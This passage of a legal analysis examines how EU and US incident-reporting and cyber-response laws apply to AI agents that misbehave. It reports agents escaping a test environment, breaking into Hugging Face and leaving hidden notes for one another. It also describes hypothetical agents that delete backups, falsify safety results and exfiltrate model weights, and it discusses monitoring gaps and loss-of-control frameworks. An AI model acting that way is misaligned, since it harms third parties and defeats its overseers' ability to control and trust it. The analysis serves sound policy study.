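### Large-scale incidents and EU-CyCLONe

Each member state must have a cyber crisis authority and a plan for large-scale incidents. The European cyber crisis liaison organisation network, EU-CyCLONe, brings these authorities together. The Commission takes part as a member if an incident is likely to have a significant impact on services that NIS2 covers, and is otherwise an observer. The network assesses the consequences of a crisis, proposes ways to reduce the damage and helps political leaders decide what to do, but it cannot give orders to companies.

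A managed service provider might use one AI agent to administer hospital networks in Austria and Germany. If the agent wiped systems in both countries, the event could be a large-scale incident and could involve EU-CyCLONe, even though the provider had granted every permission the agent used. The definition sets no minimum number of victims, but the impact in each country must be significant.

### Whether an AI developer is covered

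The sectors NIS2 covers do not include AI development, so an AI developer can come under the directive only through another of its activities. Three such activities are plausible routes.

An AI developer is most likely to fall under NIS2 as a cloud computing provider. The directive defines a cloud service as one that gives customers on-demand, remote access to a scalable and elastic pool of shared computing resources. Under the preamble, this includes software as a service, meaning programs that customers use over the internet. A developer that sells access to its models this way probably fits the definition. If it has no office in the EU but offers the service there, it must appoint a representative in a member state.

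A developer whose agents run customers' networks could also count as a managed service provider, because that category covers remote "active administration" of computer systems.

The third possibility is a "research organisation", whose primary goal is applied research or experimental development for commercial use. A laboratory that has not yet released a product fits this description better than a company that earns billions from subscriptions. A laboratory that does all its work in California would probably be outside the directive, because NIS2 applies to organizations that provide services or carry out activities in the EU.

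NIS2 leaves out data centers that a company runs for its own purposes, so owning a large one is not enough to bring a developer under the directive. A developer that lets customers download its models and offers no online service may well have no duties under NIS2. It could still have duties under the EU AI Act, which has its own definition of a "serious incident".

### The four test events

The table assumes that the hospital is in the EU and large enough for NIS2 to apply.

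| Test event | Incident under Article 6? | Significant? | Who must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken deletion | Yes | Arguable | The hospital, if significant |
| Forbidden copy | Yes | Probably, if it involves many or very sensitive records | The hospital, if significant |
| Misuse inside the developer | Yes for altered results; for weights, if confidentiality is lost | Exfiltrated weights, probably; altered results, uncertain | The developer, if NIS2 covers it |
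| Third-party entry | Yes, if it compromises data or services | Depends on the effect, or on suspected malicious access | The system owner, if NIS2 covers it |

The mistaken deletion destroyed stored data, so it is clearly an incident. NIS2 has no exclusion for good-faith work. Whether the deletion is significant depends on how one reads "capable of causing" severe disruption. Losing a backup disrupts nothing by itself, but if the hospital has no other copy, one more fault could force it to close wards, so the deletion is probably significant. If the hospital keeps another backup elsewhere, the deletion is probably not significant, and reporting it is voluntary.

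The forbidden copy is easier to classify as an incident under NIS2 than under any of the laws that require an absence of authority. The records have gone somewhere the hospital had ruled out, which compromises their confidentiality, and exposure of diagnoses can cause patients considerable non-material damage. Article 23 could apply even though patient care continued, because it defines an impact on "the provision of their services" to include damage to other people. The UK's 2018 Regulations have no equivalent provision on damage to others.

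If an AI developer is a cloud provider, the Commission's criterion on trade secrets matters most for misuse inside the company. The criterion sets no minimum loss and doesn't require malice or unauthorized access. Model weights that a company keeps secret are very likely a trade secret, so an agent that sends them outside the company causes a significant incident even if it had permission to read them. The criterion also covers an incident that is capable of leading to exfiltration. Moving the weights between two equally secure internal servers would probably not qualify.

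Altered safety test results compromise the integrity of data, but the specific limits for cloud providers concern data "related to the provision" of the cloud service, which may not include research records. The incident is more likely to meet the financial limit, because the Commission counts extra staff costs and outside advice as losses, and repeating a large set of safety tests could cost more than €500,000. If one employee can correct the results in an afternoon, the developer does not have to report the incident.

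When an AI enters a third party's system, the system's owner can usually suspect malice from the start. If a European cloud provider found an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, it would have good reason to treat the access as malicious, unauthorized and capable of severe disruption, and it would have to report the intrusion on that basis. The first report wouldn't be a mistake even if it later turned out that no human had wanted the attack.

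The developer whose agent broke in generally has no duty to report, because the entry did not affect its own services. But Article 30 lets any organization, including one outside the directive's scope, voluntarily notify a CSIRT of significant incidents, threats and near misses. The developer could use this to warn the authorities about a victim that has not noticed the break-in. Apart from any criminal investigation, a voluntary report cannot create new obligations for the organization that makes it.

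### What a definition based on effects misses

NIS2 covers careless and well-meaning agents better than the other laws do, but it is weak on agents that misuse their access without causing measurable harm. For example, the notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another through a shared login did not compromise any data or service. Similar notes could be an incident under FISMA, whose definition includes policy violations, but under NIS2 they would at most be a sign of a near miss.

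The billing agent's list of local politicians' illnesses is a similar problem, as long as the list stays inside the hospital. A regulator could argue that confidentiality includes limits on what people use data for, but the hospital could reasonably disagree until someone without a right to the list had opened it. Even then, the hospital might only have to report if the damage was considerable.

An agent could also accumulate far more access than it needs and do nothing with it. The criterion on unauthorized access wouldn't apply if administrators had approved each permission and nobody suspected malice. A regulator might find fault with the hospital's access controls, but the hospital would have no incident to report.

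The rule on recurring incidents partly makes up for this at digital companies. If an agent makes the same mistake three times in six months and each mistake costs a large cloud provider €200,000, the €600,000 total makes the three a significant incident. The company would have to recognize the common cause, though, which is hard if different teams repaired the damage and none of them recorded that an agent had caused it.

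### National differences and pending changes

NIS2 sets minimum requirements, so member states can make their reporting rules stricter. The Commission's numerical criteria don't cover hospitals, so countries have more room to differ over what counts as "severe" or "considerable" in that sector. States also choose whether to include local government and educational institutions, so a university laboratory that trains AI models might have duties in some countries but not others. Each state also decides how far its regulators can fine public bodies, including public hospitals.

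Two sets of amendments are under negotiation. One, the Digital Omnibus, would amend several digital laws. The Commission published it on November 19, 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2025), a marked-up text of NIS2. The proposal would let companies file the reports they owe under NIS2, data-protection law and financial rules through a single entry point. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* calls this principle "report once, share many". Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's analysis, finds that the existing thresholds and deadlines would stay the same, so the proposal would change where a hospital reports an agent's mistake but not whether it has to.

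France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden resisted even this limited change in the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). According to Agenda Digitale's *Cyber, Europa divisa*, they argued that national reporting channels already work and that most of the organizations concerned operate in one country. They also feared that a central store of information about weaknesses across the EU would endanger national security. The Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its position on the package on October 21, 2026.

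The Commission proposed further amendments to NIS2 on January 20, 2026. *New EU Cybersecurity Package* (Karniyevich, 2026) reports that they would adjust the scope for health care and some other sectors, and move some companies from the essential to the important category. National Law Review's *European Commission Announces New Cybersecurity Package* (2026) adds that they would further harmonize incident reporting and require certain organizations to disclose details of ransom payments. Neither account mentions making the definition of an incident depend on authorization, or adding a category for AI developers. The Commission hoped for political agreement by early 2027, after which member states would have a year to change their laws.

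## What United States agencies may do once an event is a cyber incident

US cyber law gives federal agencies much less power over private companies than European regulators or Australia's government have. US agencies can receive a report about an AI agent's misconduct, help a company that asks for help and sometimes demand information. With a few exceptions for particular industries, they can order changes only to the government's own systems. A European regulator, by contrast, can order a large hospital to cut off an AI agent that is deleting its files, and Australia's government can enter an operator's network itself as a last resort.

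These four kinds of response authority come from different laws, and only some of them depend on whether the agent acted without authority.

| Response authority | Main source | Who must comply | Must the act be unauthorized? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving reports | FISMA; CIRCIA once its rule takes effect; otherwise voluntary reports | Federal agencies now, covered entities later | Yes under CIRCIA; not always under FISMA; no for voluntary reports |
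| Helping on request | 6 U.S.C. 659 | Nobody | Seldom matters in practice |
| Compelling information | CIRCIA subpoenas; criminal investigations | Covered entities; anyone with evidence of a crime | Usually, but suspicion is enough to start |
| Directing action | Emergency directives under 44 U.S.C. 3553(h) | Federal agencies | No |

### Presidential Policy Directive 41

Presidential Policy Directive 41, the Obama administration's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), divides the work of responding to cyber incidents among federal agencies. It defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that actually or imminently endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers, networks, the information on them or the infrastructure they control. An exploitable vulnerability may also count.

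This definition does not require that anyone acted without authority. It omits the words "without lawful authority", which appear in a similar clause in FISMA and CIRCIA. The directive's opening paragraph lists malfunction and human error among the dangers to the country's infrastructure, alongside malicious activity and acts of nature. An AI agent that deletes a hospital's backups through its own administrator account therefore causes a cyber incident under the directive. A suspected leak could still raise the question of who had permission to see the data, as under NIS2.

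A cyber incident is significant if it is likely to cause the same kinds of harm that make a federal agency's incident "major" under OMB's general test, such as harm to national security or public health. For significant incidents, the directive gives each of three lines of work a lead agency:

- The FBI leads threat response, which includes investigating, collecting evidence, establishing who was responsible and finding other victims.
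- The Department of Homeland Security leads asset response through a center that is now part of CISA. Its staff help victims protect their systems, fix weaknesses and recover.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support, such as analyzing trends in threats.

Threat response assumes an adversary more than the other two do. The directive puts the FBI in charge of it because a foreign government could often be involved in a significant incident. If a company knows that its own agent altered its records, there may be nobody to pursue. The FBI could still preserve evidence and look for other victims, and asset response would work much as it does after an attack.

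Agencies can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group to manage a significant incident. They must form one if the incident affects a company that the government lists as running infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic. Private companies may join, but the group gains no power to give them orders.

Section VII of the directive leaves every agency's legal authorities unchanged. Officials can therefore use a very broad definition to decide who should work on an AI agent's misconduct, but they need a separate law to compel anyone to do anything.

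The directive is probably still in force, though the evidence is indirect. According to CISA's *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*, the current version of the plan that implements it dates from December 2016 and applies to significant incidents. CISA marked the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update Public Comment Draft* (2024) as pre-decisional and extended the comment period to February 14, 2025 (CISA, 2024). There is no sign that a final version followed. In August 2025, CISA's page about the plan still cited the directive.

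ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* names two older documents that President Trump rescinded in June 2026, and Directive 41 is not one of them. No other withdrawal is known, so the directive and the plan, both from 2016, are most likely still in effect.

### Reports and help

Private companies' reports to CISA were still voluntary in November 2026, according to MeriTalk. CISA can read a voluntary report without deciding whether the event meets any definition, so a hospital could describe an AI agent's mistake and say it doesn't know whether the agent had authority.

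Under 6 U.S.C. 659, CISA can provide technical assistance and incident response to private companies and government bodies that request it, including help finding the cause and repairing the damage. The section covers both incidents, which must be "without lawful authority", and cybersecurity risks, which include threats to a system and vulnerabilities in it. An agent with far more access than its job requires is arguably a vulnerability even before it does anything wrong.

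A dispute about the word "incident" is unlikely to stop CISA from helping. A company that has asked for help has no reason to argue that CISA lacks the power to give it. The statute leaves the decision to CISA's discretion, so outsiders would have trouble challenging it, and CISA can also refuse to help.

An agency's capacity to respond may matter more than the legal definition of a cyber incident. In November 2026, senators questioned Michael LoSapio, the nominee to lead CISA, about proposed cuts to the agency's budget and staff, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. An agency with too few responders would probably help a hospital under attack before a software company whose AI research agent had misbehaved.

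### Demands for information

Once the CIRCIA rule takes effect, section 681d of title 6 will let CISA pursue a covered entity that failed to file a required report. CISA must first have reason to believe, from press coverage or information the government already holds, that a reportable incident occurred. It then asks the entity for information. If the entity doesn't answer adequately within 72 hours, CISA's director can issue a subpoena. If the entity ignores the subpoena, CISA can refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can ask a court to enforce it.

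State and local governments are exempt, so CISA could not subpoena a county hospital.

A company might object that the event was not an incident under CIRCIA because its agent had valid credentials. This objection is weak at the subpoena stage, because one purpose of the subpoena is to find out whether a reportable incident occurred. CISA would ask for evidence of what the agent was authorized to do, such as its prompts and settings. Companies also have a reason to report before CISA issues a subpoena. CISA can pass information it obtains by subpoena to prosecutors or regulators if the facts may justify a case, while regulators generally can't base an enforcement action on a CIRCIA report alone.

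CISA already has a narrower subpoena power under section 659. If it finds a vulnerable system on the internet that appears to belong to critical infrastructure, but cannot tell who owns it, it can demand the owner's contact details from, for example, an internet provider, even if nobody has broken in. CISA could use this power to warn a possible victim of the third-party entry, but not to learn what the agent did there.

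The FBI can begin work without a cyber incident. The 2008 Attorney General's Guidelines for Domestic FBI Operations let agents open an assessment for an authorized purpose, such as detecting crime, without specific facts that suggest a crime. A preliminary investigation requires information or an allegation that a federal crime or a threat to national security may have occurred or may occur. A full investigation requires facts that reasonably indicate such a crime or threat, and agents can then ask a judge for search warrants and wiretaps.

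In computer misuse cases, authorization matters because it is an element of the crime under investigation, which will often be a CFAA offence. But agents can start investigating long before anyone has proved that access was unauthorized or that someone intended it. When Hugging Face reported its intrusion, it knew it had not let the intruder in but didn't know who was responsible. Those facts would easily support a preliminary investigation and probably a full one.

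The FBI has less basis to investigate an agent's misconduct inside its deployer's own network. If the logs show that an agent with valid access made a mistake, and there is no sign that a person directed it, there may be no suspected crime. The FBI would have more reason to investigate if model weights were copied, because an employee or a foreign government might be responsible, and theft of trade secrets is itself a federal crime.

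### Orders to federal agencies and a few industries

The strongest general power to direct action is in 44 U.S.C. 3553, *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary*. Subsection (h) lets the Secretary of Homeland Security, who acts through CISA in practice, issue an emergency directive to the head of a federal agency. The Secretary must first know of or reasonably suspect a "threat, vulnerability, or incident" that poses a substantial threat to an agency's information security. The directive can require any lawful action in operating the affected system.

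Because a threat or vulnerability is enough, the Secretary can act without settling whether an AI agent had authority. If an agent at a VA hospital were deleting files through its administrator account, the Secretary could direct the VA to revoke the account while lawyers were still discussing what the agent's instructions meant. Paragraph (4) of subsection (h) limits directives to protecting agency information from unauthorized access, use or destruction, and to fixing or guarding against identified security risks. The second aim is wide enough to cover an agent that misuses access it holds.

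The directive must use the least intrusive means and last for the shortest practicable time. It can also cover systems that a contractor runs for an agency, but the Secretary issues it to the agency head. If the VA hired a company to run the agent, the VA would have to make the company comply.

CISA can also search civilian agencies' systems for threats without the agencies' permission or advance notice. In an imminent emergency, the Secretary can use CISA's intrusion prevention tools on an agency's systems if a directive would probably be too slow. These tools inspect traffic entering and leaving a network, so they could block an agent from sending records out but would do little to stop one from deleting files inside it.

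None of this applies to national security systems or to certain military and intelligence systems. According to ExecutiveGov, the June 2026 memorandum lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) issue emergency directives to agencies for national security systems.

Regulators of some private industries have similar powers. After the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline operators to adopt specific security measures. The agency can issue such orders to protect transportation security, whatever the source of the danger.

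Electricity law is less helpful with AI agents. Under section 215A of the Federal Power Act, the Secretary of Energy can order emergency measures once the president declares a grid security emergency. A solar storm or a physical attack can qualify, but an electronic disturbance must involve a "malicious act". The president would have trouble using this provision if a utility's own AI agent blacked out a region by mistake. Neither industry's law covers a company merely because it develops AI.

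### Declaring a significant incident

The Cyber Response and Recovery Act of 2021 lets the Secretary of Homeland Security declare a significant incident after consulting the National Cyber Director. The Secretary must find that a specific significant incident has happened or is likely to happen imminently, and that resources other than the Act's own fund will probably be insufficient.

The 2021 Act measures significance by the same kinds of harm as Directive 41, but takes its definition of "incident" from FISMA. It therefore brings back the phrase "without lawful authority", along with FISMA's alternative, a violation of law or security policy. Oddly, if the Act is read literally, a breach of a private AI company's own security policy could be an incident, though it is not enough under CIRCIA. The Secretary could then declare the incident significant if the harm was grave enough.

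A declaration lasts up to 120 days, and the Secretary can renew it. CISA then coordinates federal help for victims, and the fund can pay for technical help, replacement equipment and grants, including for private companies. Congress provided $100 million, split into $20 million a year from 2022 to 2026. As enacted, the money remains available until September 30, 2028, and the power to make declarations expires that November.

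The declaration gives agencies no power to order a private company to do anything, so it would be of little use against a wealthy developer that could stop its agent but was unwilling to. It would be useful if an agent disabled computers at hundreds of hospitals that could not afford repairs.

### What agencies did after the July 2026 breaches

Hugging Face's report to law enforcement led to the earliest known federal involvement. The FBI learned of the intrusion before OpenAI realized its own agents were responsible, according to The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, which drew on Reuters' sources. OpenAI and Hugging Face first spoke about it on or around July 20, a week after the attack ended. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't identify any.

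The FBI declined to comment, so the public doesn't know whether it opened an investigation or on what basis. TechTarget's *OpenAI models escape containment, hack Hugging Face* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. His view doesn't bind prosecutors, but it points to the difficulty of proving intent under the CFAA.

The cyber agencies' main public response was voluntary guidance, which CISA, the NSA and a Commerce Department center for AI standards published in October (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The agencies wrote that the summer's incidents introduced "novel considerations for incident prevention, response, and reporting", mainly because the systems could act on their own and had advanced hacking skills. They did not base the guidance on a finding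 that anyone had broken the law.

The guidance recommends that developers strengthen their test environments for agents and check those environments for unauthorized communication, such as the notes OpenAI's agents had left for one another. It warns against relying only on other AI systems for monitoring. It also recommends that companies write "shut down policies" specifying when to take a model or test offline, and let independent auditors assess their controls. Senior executives should be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

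Johnson called it the government's most detailed advice on securing these test environments. He also reported that Google, Meta and other companies had disclosed breaches similar to OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that many researchers at leading AI companies thought hundreds or even thousands of escapes might have occurred over the summer. Those numbers are a guess about undetected events, but they help explain why the agencies wrote for the whole industry.

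On November 30, CISA said it had responded to many incidents in which attackers used AI tools against federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. Existing definitions and procedures applied without difficulty in those cases because a hostile person was using the AI.

A presidential memorandum of August 2026, also aimed at hostile people, creates a program for private companies to carry out cyber operations under federal control. The targets are foreign groups that commit cyber-enabled crime, according to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*. The program does not give anyone the right to disable an American developer's agent.

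In August, 23 members of Congress wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the company had not released the relevant logs (MeriTalk, *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*). Unlike a committee's subpoena, a letter from individual members does not oblige a company to answer. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to set federal safety standards and test models more rigorously (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). They wrote again on November 18 to Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House task force on the subject, asking for strong security standards for autonomous agents (*US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences*, 2026).

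ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes two bills introduced in November. The AI INSIGHT Act would have CISA help civilian agencies see which AI agents are on their networks, limit each agent's access and shut it off if necessary. The ROOT CAUSE Act would set up a board at CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI. The board could recommend changes but not enforce them. Neither bill, as described, would let CISA stop an agent inside a private company.

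By December the parties disagreed about whether agencies needed new powers. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats wanted new security requirements for AI companies, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws. The Republican complaint is stronger for the break-ins at other organizations than for an agent's misconduct inside its developer's own network, where there may be no cyber law to enforce.

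### When loss of control becomes an emergency

A government with more powers would still have to decide when to use them. In a July 2025 RAND report, Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for an emergency response to a loss of control. They also found that AI companies' published safety frameworks differed on when to escalate a problem. Early detection depended on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking.

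Somani and colleagues also doubted that ordinary security tools, such as firewalls and malware detection, would be enough. These tools are essential, but containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. The researchers recommended that governments agree on a definition and criteria for detection, and consider requiring companies to report AI incidents. They also recommended that developers write escalation procedures and practice using them.

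*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) offers a partial answer. It divides loss-of-control events into accidental ones, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to supervise, and adversarial ones, in which an AI deliberately undermines human control. It recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, and a planned series of escalating measures for an adversary that adapts.

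He then sorts the responses into three classes of severity:

| Class | Accidental event | Adversarial event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automated kill switches, isolation, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, targeted isolation, use of other AI systems as a countermeasure |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, international response |
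| 2 | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power, despite catastrophic side effects |

Gruetzemacher's framework tells officials what they might do at each level, but gives them little help in recognizing which level they have reached, because it leaves out detection and verification. It also covers only catastrophic events in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI's July incidents would not qualify, since the company revoked its agents' credentials and took the server offline. Much of his class 1 list would also need legal authority that American cyber law doesn't provide, and he acknowledges that the escalating measures require authorization at the national security level.

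The October 2026 guidance covers the kind of event that has actually happened, but it leaves companies to set the thresholds. Each developer would write its own shutdown policy, so two developers could respond differently to the same behavior.

### Misuse inside the developer

If an AI company's agent uses its valid access to falsify safety test results or copy model weights, the act is a cyber incident under Directive 41 as soon as it jeopardizes the company's information. The directive doesn't require the company to tell anyone.

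The company would have to discover the misuse first. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to review. Even if the company discovers the misuse, the government might not be told, because CIRCIA will require a report only if the developer is covered and the loss is substantial.

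In *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), the chair of a House cybersecurity subcommittee describes the executive order of June 2026 as calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government early access to advanced models. Officials could use that access to measure how well a model hacks, but not to find out what the model had done on the company's research servers.

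An employee is a more likely source. If she told CISA that an agent had copied the weights, Directive 41 would require CISA to alert the other relevant agencies quickly. Once the CIRCIA rule is in force, her account could also give CISA grounds to question a covered developer and then issue a subpoena. Somani and colleagues recommended disclosure channels and protection for such employees.

If the developer asked for help, CISA could send responders regardless of what the agent had been permitted to do. Some of their usual methods would be useful, such as reducing each account's access and keeping logs where the agent can't alter them. They would have less experience judging why an AI system behaved as it did. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to do that after the attack on Hugging Face, although Johnson reports that critics think developers should use more established incident-response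 firms. The FBI could also help if it suspected that a person had directed the copying.

General cyber law gives no federal agency the power to order the developer to switch the agent off. An emergency directive doesn't apply to a private company's research systems, a subpoena only obtains information, and a declaration of a significant incident provides money and coordination. With a warrant, the FBI could seize servers that held evidence of a crime, which might also stop the agent. But a judge would have to find probable cause, which is hard to show if nobody intended the misuse. TechTarget noted that members of Congress have introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to shut their systems down, but it is an AI safety bill and had not passed when the misuse at OpenAI took place.

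If the agent's behavior posed a substantial threat to federal information, the Secretary of Homeland Security could still issue an emergency directive requiring civilian agencies to disconnect from the developer's products. The developer would lose federal business and might shut the agent down as a result, but it could lawfully leave the agent running on its own servers.

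## Other definitions: banking, securities and AI safety law

An agency usually needs a report of an event before it can respond. Under CIRCIA, whether an event must be reported will depend on whether an AI agent acted "without lawful authority", but other American rules use different tests. The banking regulators' definition depends on harm and doesn't mention authority. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) kept the word "unauthorized" but said that it generally includes accidents. California and New York have begun to define incidents by what an AI model does.

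### Banks: actual harm from any cause

US banks must notify their main federal regulator of a serious computer failure within 36 hours of determining that it has occurred. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, set this requirement in *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021). The rule defines a computer-security incident as an occurrence that results in "actual harm" to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or the information on it. The definition does not mention authorization or an attacker, and the agencies list "personnel errors" and non-malicious failures of hardware and software among the possible causes.

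A bank has to report only a "notification incident". This is an incident that has materially disrupted or degraded one of the following, or is reasonably likely to do so:

- the bank's ability to operate or to serve a material portion of its customers;
- a business line whose failure would cost the bank a material amount of revenue, profit or franchise value;
- operations whose failure would threaten the financial stability of the United States.

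If a bank's AI agent uses its administrator account to lock most customers out of their accounts for a day, the bank must report it, even if the agent's credentials allowed it. The rule is much weaker on leaks. If an agent copies customer records to a forbidden storage service, it harms their confidentiality, but the bank can still operate as usual, so the copying may not count as a notification incident. Separate guidance covers "unauthorized access to customer information", which would again require the bank to determine whether the agent's access was authorized.

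The agencies had proposed a broader definition. According to Morgan Lewis' *Federal banking agencies adopt new computer security incident notification requirements* (2021), the final rule removed potential harm and violations of internal policies or procedures from the definition. The provision on policy violations had resembled the one in FISMA. Most commenters had called the proposed definition too broad, and several had asked the agencies to remove policy violations. An agent that breaks a bank's written rules without harming anything therefore doesn't cause an incident under the banking rule, although the same conduct at a federal agency would count as an incident.

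The rule also requires companies that provide certain services to banks to tell each affected bank as soon as possible once they determine that an incident has caused, or is reasonably likely to cause, a material disruption of four hours or more. This duty could apply to a company that runs AI agents for banks if the rule covers its services. CIRCIA generally would not require a provider to report harm that only its customers suffered, so the banking rule does more to obtain information from the company that can read the agent's logs.

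### The SEC: an accident is generally "unauthorized"

Since 2023 the SEC has required public companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident in a public filing, Form 8-K, within four business days of deciding that it is material. The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" on or through the company's information systems that jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information on them. A series of related unauthorized occurrences also counts, so a company may have to assess an agent's smaller errors together.

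When the SEC adopted the rule in July 2023, it wrote, "In general, we believe that an accidental occurrence is an unauthorized occurrence." Without that statement, the word "unauthorized" would raise the same dispute as CIRCIA's "without lawful authority". The SEC added that an accident can be an incident even without confirmed malicious activity. Its example is a company whose accidental exposure of customer data lets someone gain unauthorized access to that data.

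This is in effect the harm reading. An employee who exposes a database by mistake was usually allowed to change its settings, yet the SEC still calls the result unauthorized. If an honest mistake is unauthorized, an act that the company prohibited in writing should be too. On that reasoning, if an AI agent copied customer records against the company's written rules, its valid credentials would not be a reason for the company to withhold disclosure.

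The SEC's statement supports only limited conclusions. The words "in general" leave room for exceptions, and the example involves both the company's own mistake and outsiders who had no right to see the data. The statement also interprets a securities rule, so it doesn't bind CISA. The SEC noted that its definition was similar to CIRCIA's, but it meant that both focus on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and it declined to align them further.

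A company must disclose an incident if it is material, meaning that reasonable shareholders would probably care about it when deciding whether to invest. A hospital chain that lost one clinic's backups might not have to disclose the incident. A publicly traded AI company would probably have to disclose that its agent had copied its most valuable model weights to an outside server. The SEC's example of delayed harm is stolen intellectual property, which may hurt a company only later, as the thief sells it.

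For the developer, the definition mostly doesn't cover the agent's entry into a third party's systems. The agent acts through the developer's systems, but the event must also jeopardize those systems or the information on them. A break-in at another company might still matter to the developer's shareholders because of lawsuits or lost customers, even if it isn't the developer's own cybersecurity incident.

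### California and New York: injury for loss of control, but not for deception

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, puts reporting duties on "frontier developers", companies that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, gives four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" that results in death or bodily injury;
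- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

In California, loss of control is therefore reportable only if it injures someone or meets another part of the definition, but deception can be reportable without injury. A developer may not have to report a model that escapes its control and enters other companies' networks, but may have to report one that hides its actions from the developer.

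The legislature narrowed this definition late in the process. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill records amendments that limited some categories to events that "actually result in harm". *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the amendments made death or bodily injury a condition of the categories covering model weights and loss of control.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime. For the crimes, which include theft and extortion, the test is whether the conduct would be criminal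 "if the conduct had been committed by a human". That wording avoids part of the difficulty prosecutors have under the CFAA, because it doesn't require that a real person intended the act.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

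New York's RAISE Act originally used the term "safety incident" and covered much more. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) listed a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as one kind of safety incident. The others were theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of controls, and unauthorized use of a model. Any of these counted, even without an injury, if it provided "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, which the bill set at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

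The limb on autonomous behavior would have avoided the authorization question, because it depended on what the user had requested, not on what the agent's credentials permitted. The final law omits it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul threatened to veto the measure or replace its text with California's, and that the compromise adopted much of the California law. The version in New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same term, "critical safety incident", and the same four limbs as SB 53.

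New York did keep a shorter deadline. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the bill that introduced the changes, requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it has. A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

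OpenAI's incidents of July 2026 show how much these definitions leave to judgment. Nobody has reported a death or injury from them, so the limbs on model weights and loss of control would not apply. The deception limb is harder to rule out. The exclusion for evaluations arguably doesn't cover the agents, because their cybersecurity evaluation was meant to test whether they could exploit software, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. But exploiting a flaw in a server is not obviously a deceptive technique, and OpenAI could dispute that the conduct had materially increased a risk of mass casualties.

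### The EU AI Act and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not depend on whether the system had permission to act as it did. A leak of patient records could qualify without injuring anyone if it breached data-protection obligations. However, the reporting duties fall mainly on providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models.

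A U.S. House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large developer to restrict or shut down an AI system after a "covered incident". The term covers interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealing a capability or action from a monitoring mechanism, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage. It also covers a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, whether or not anyone is hurt.

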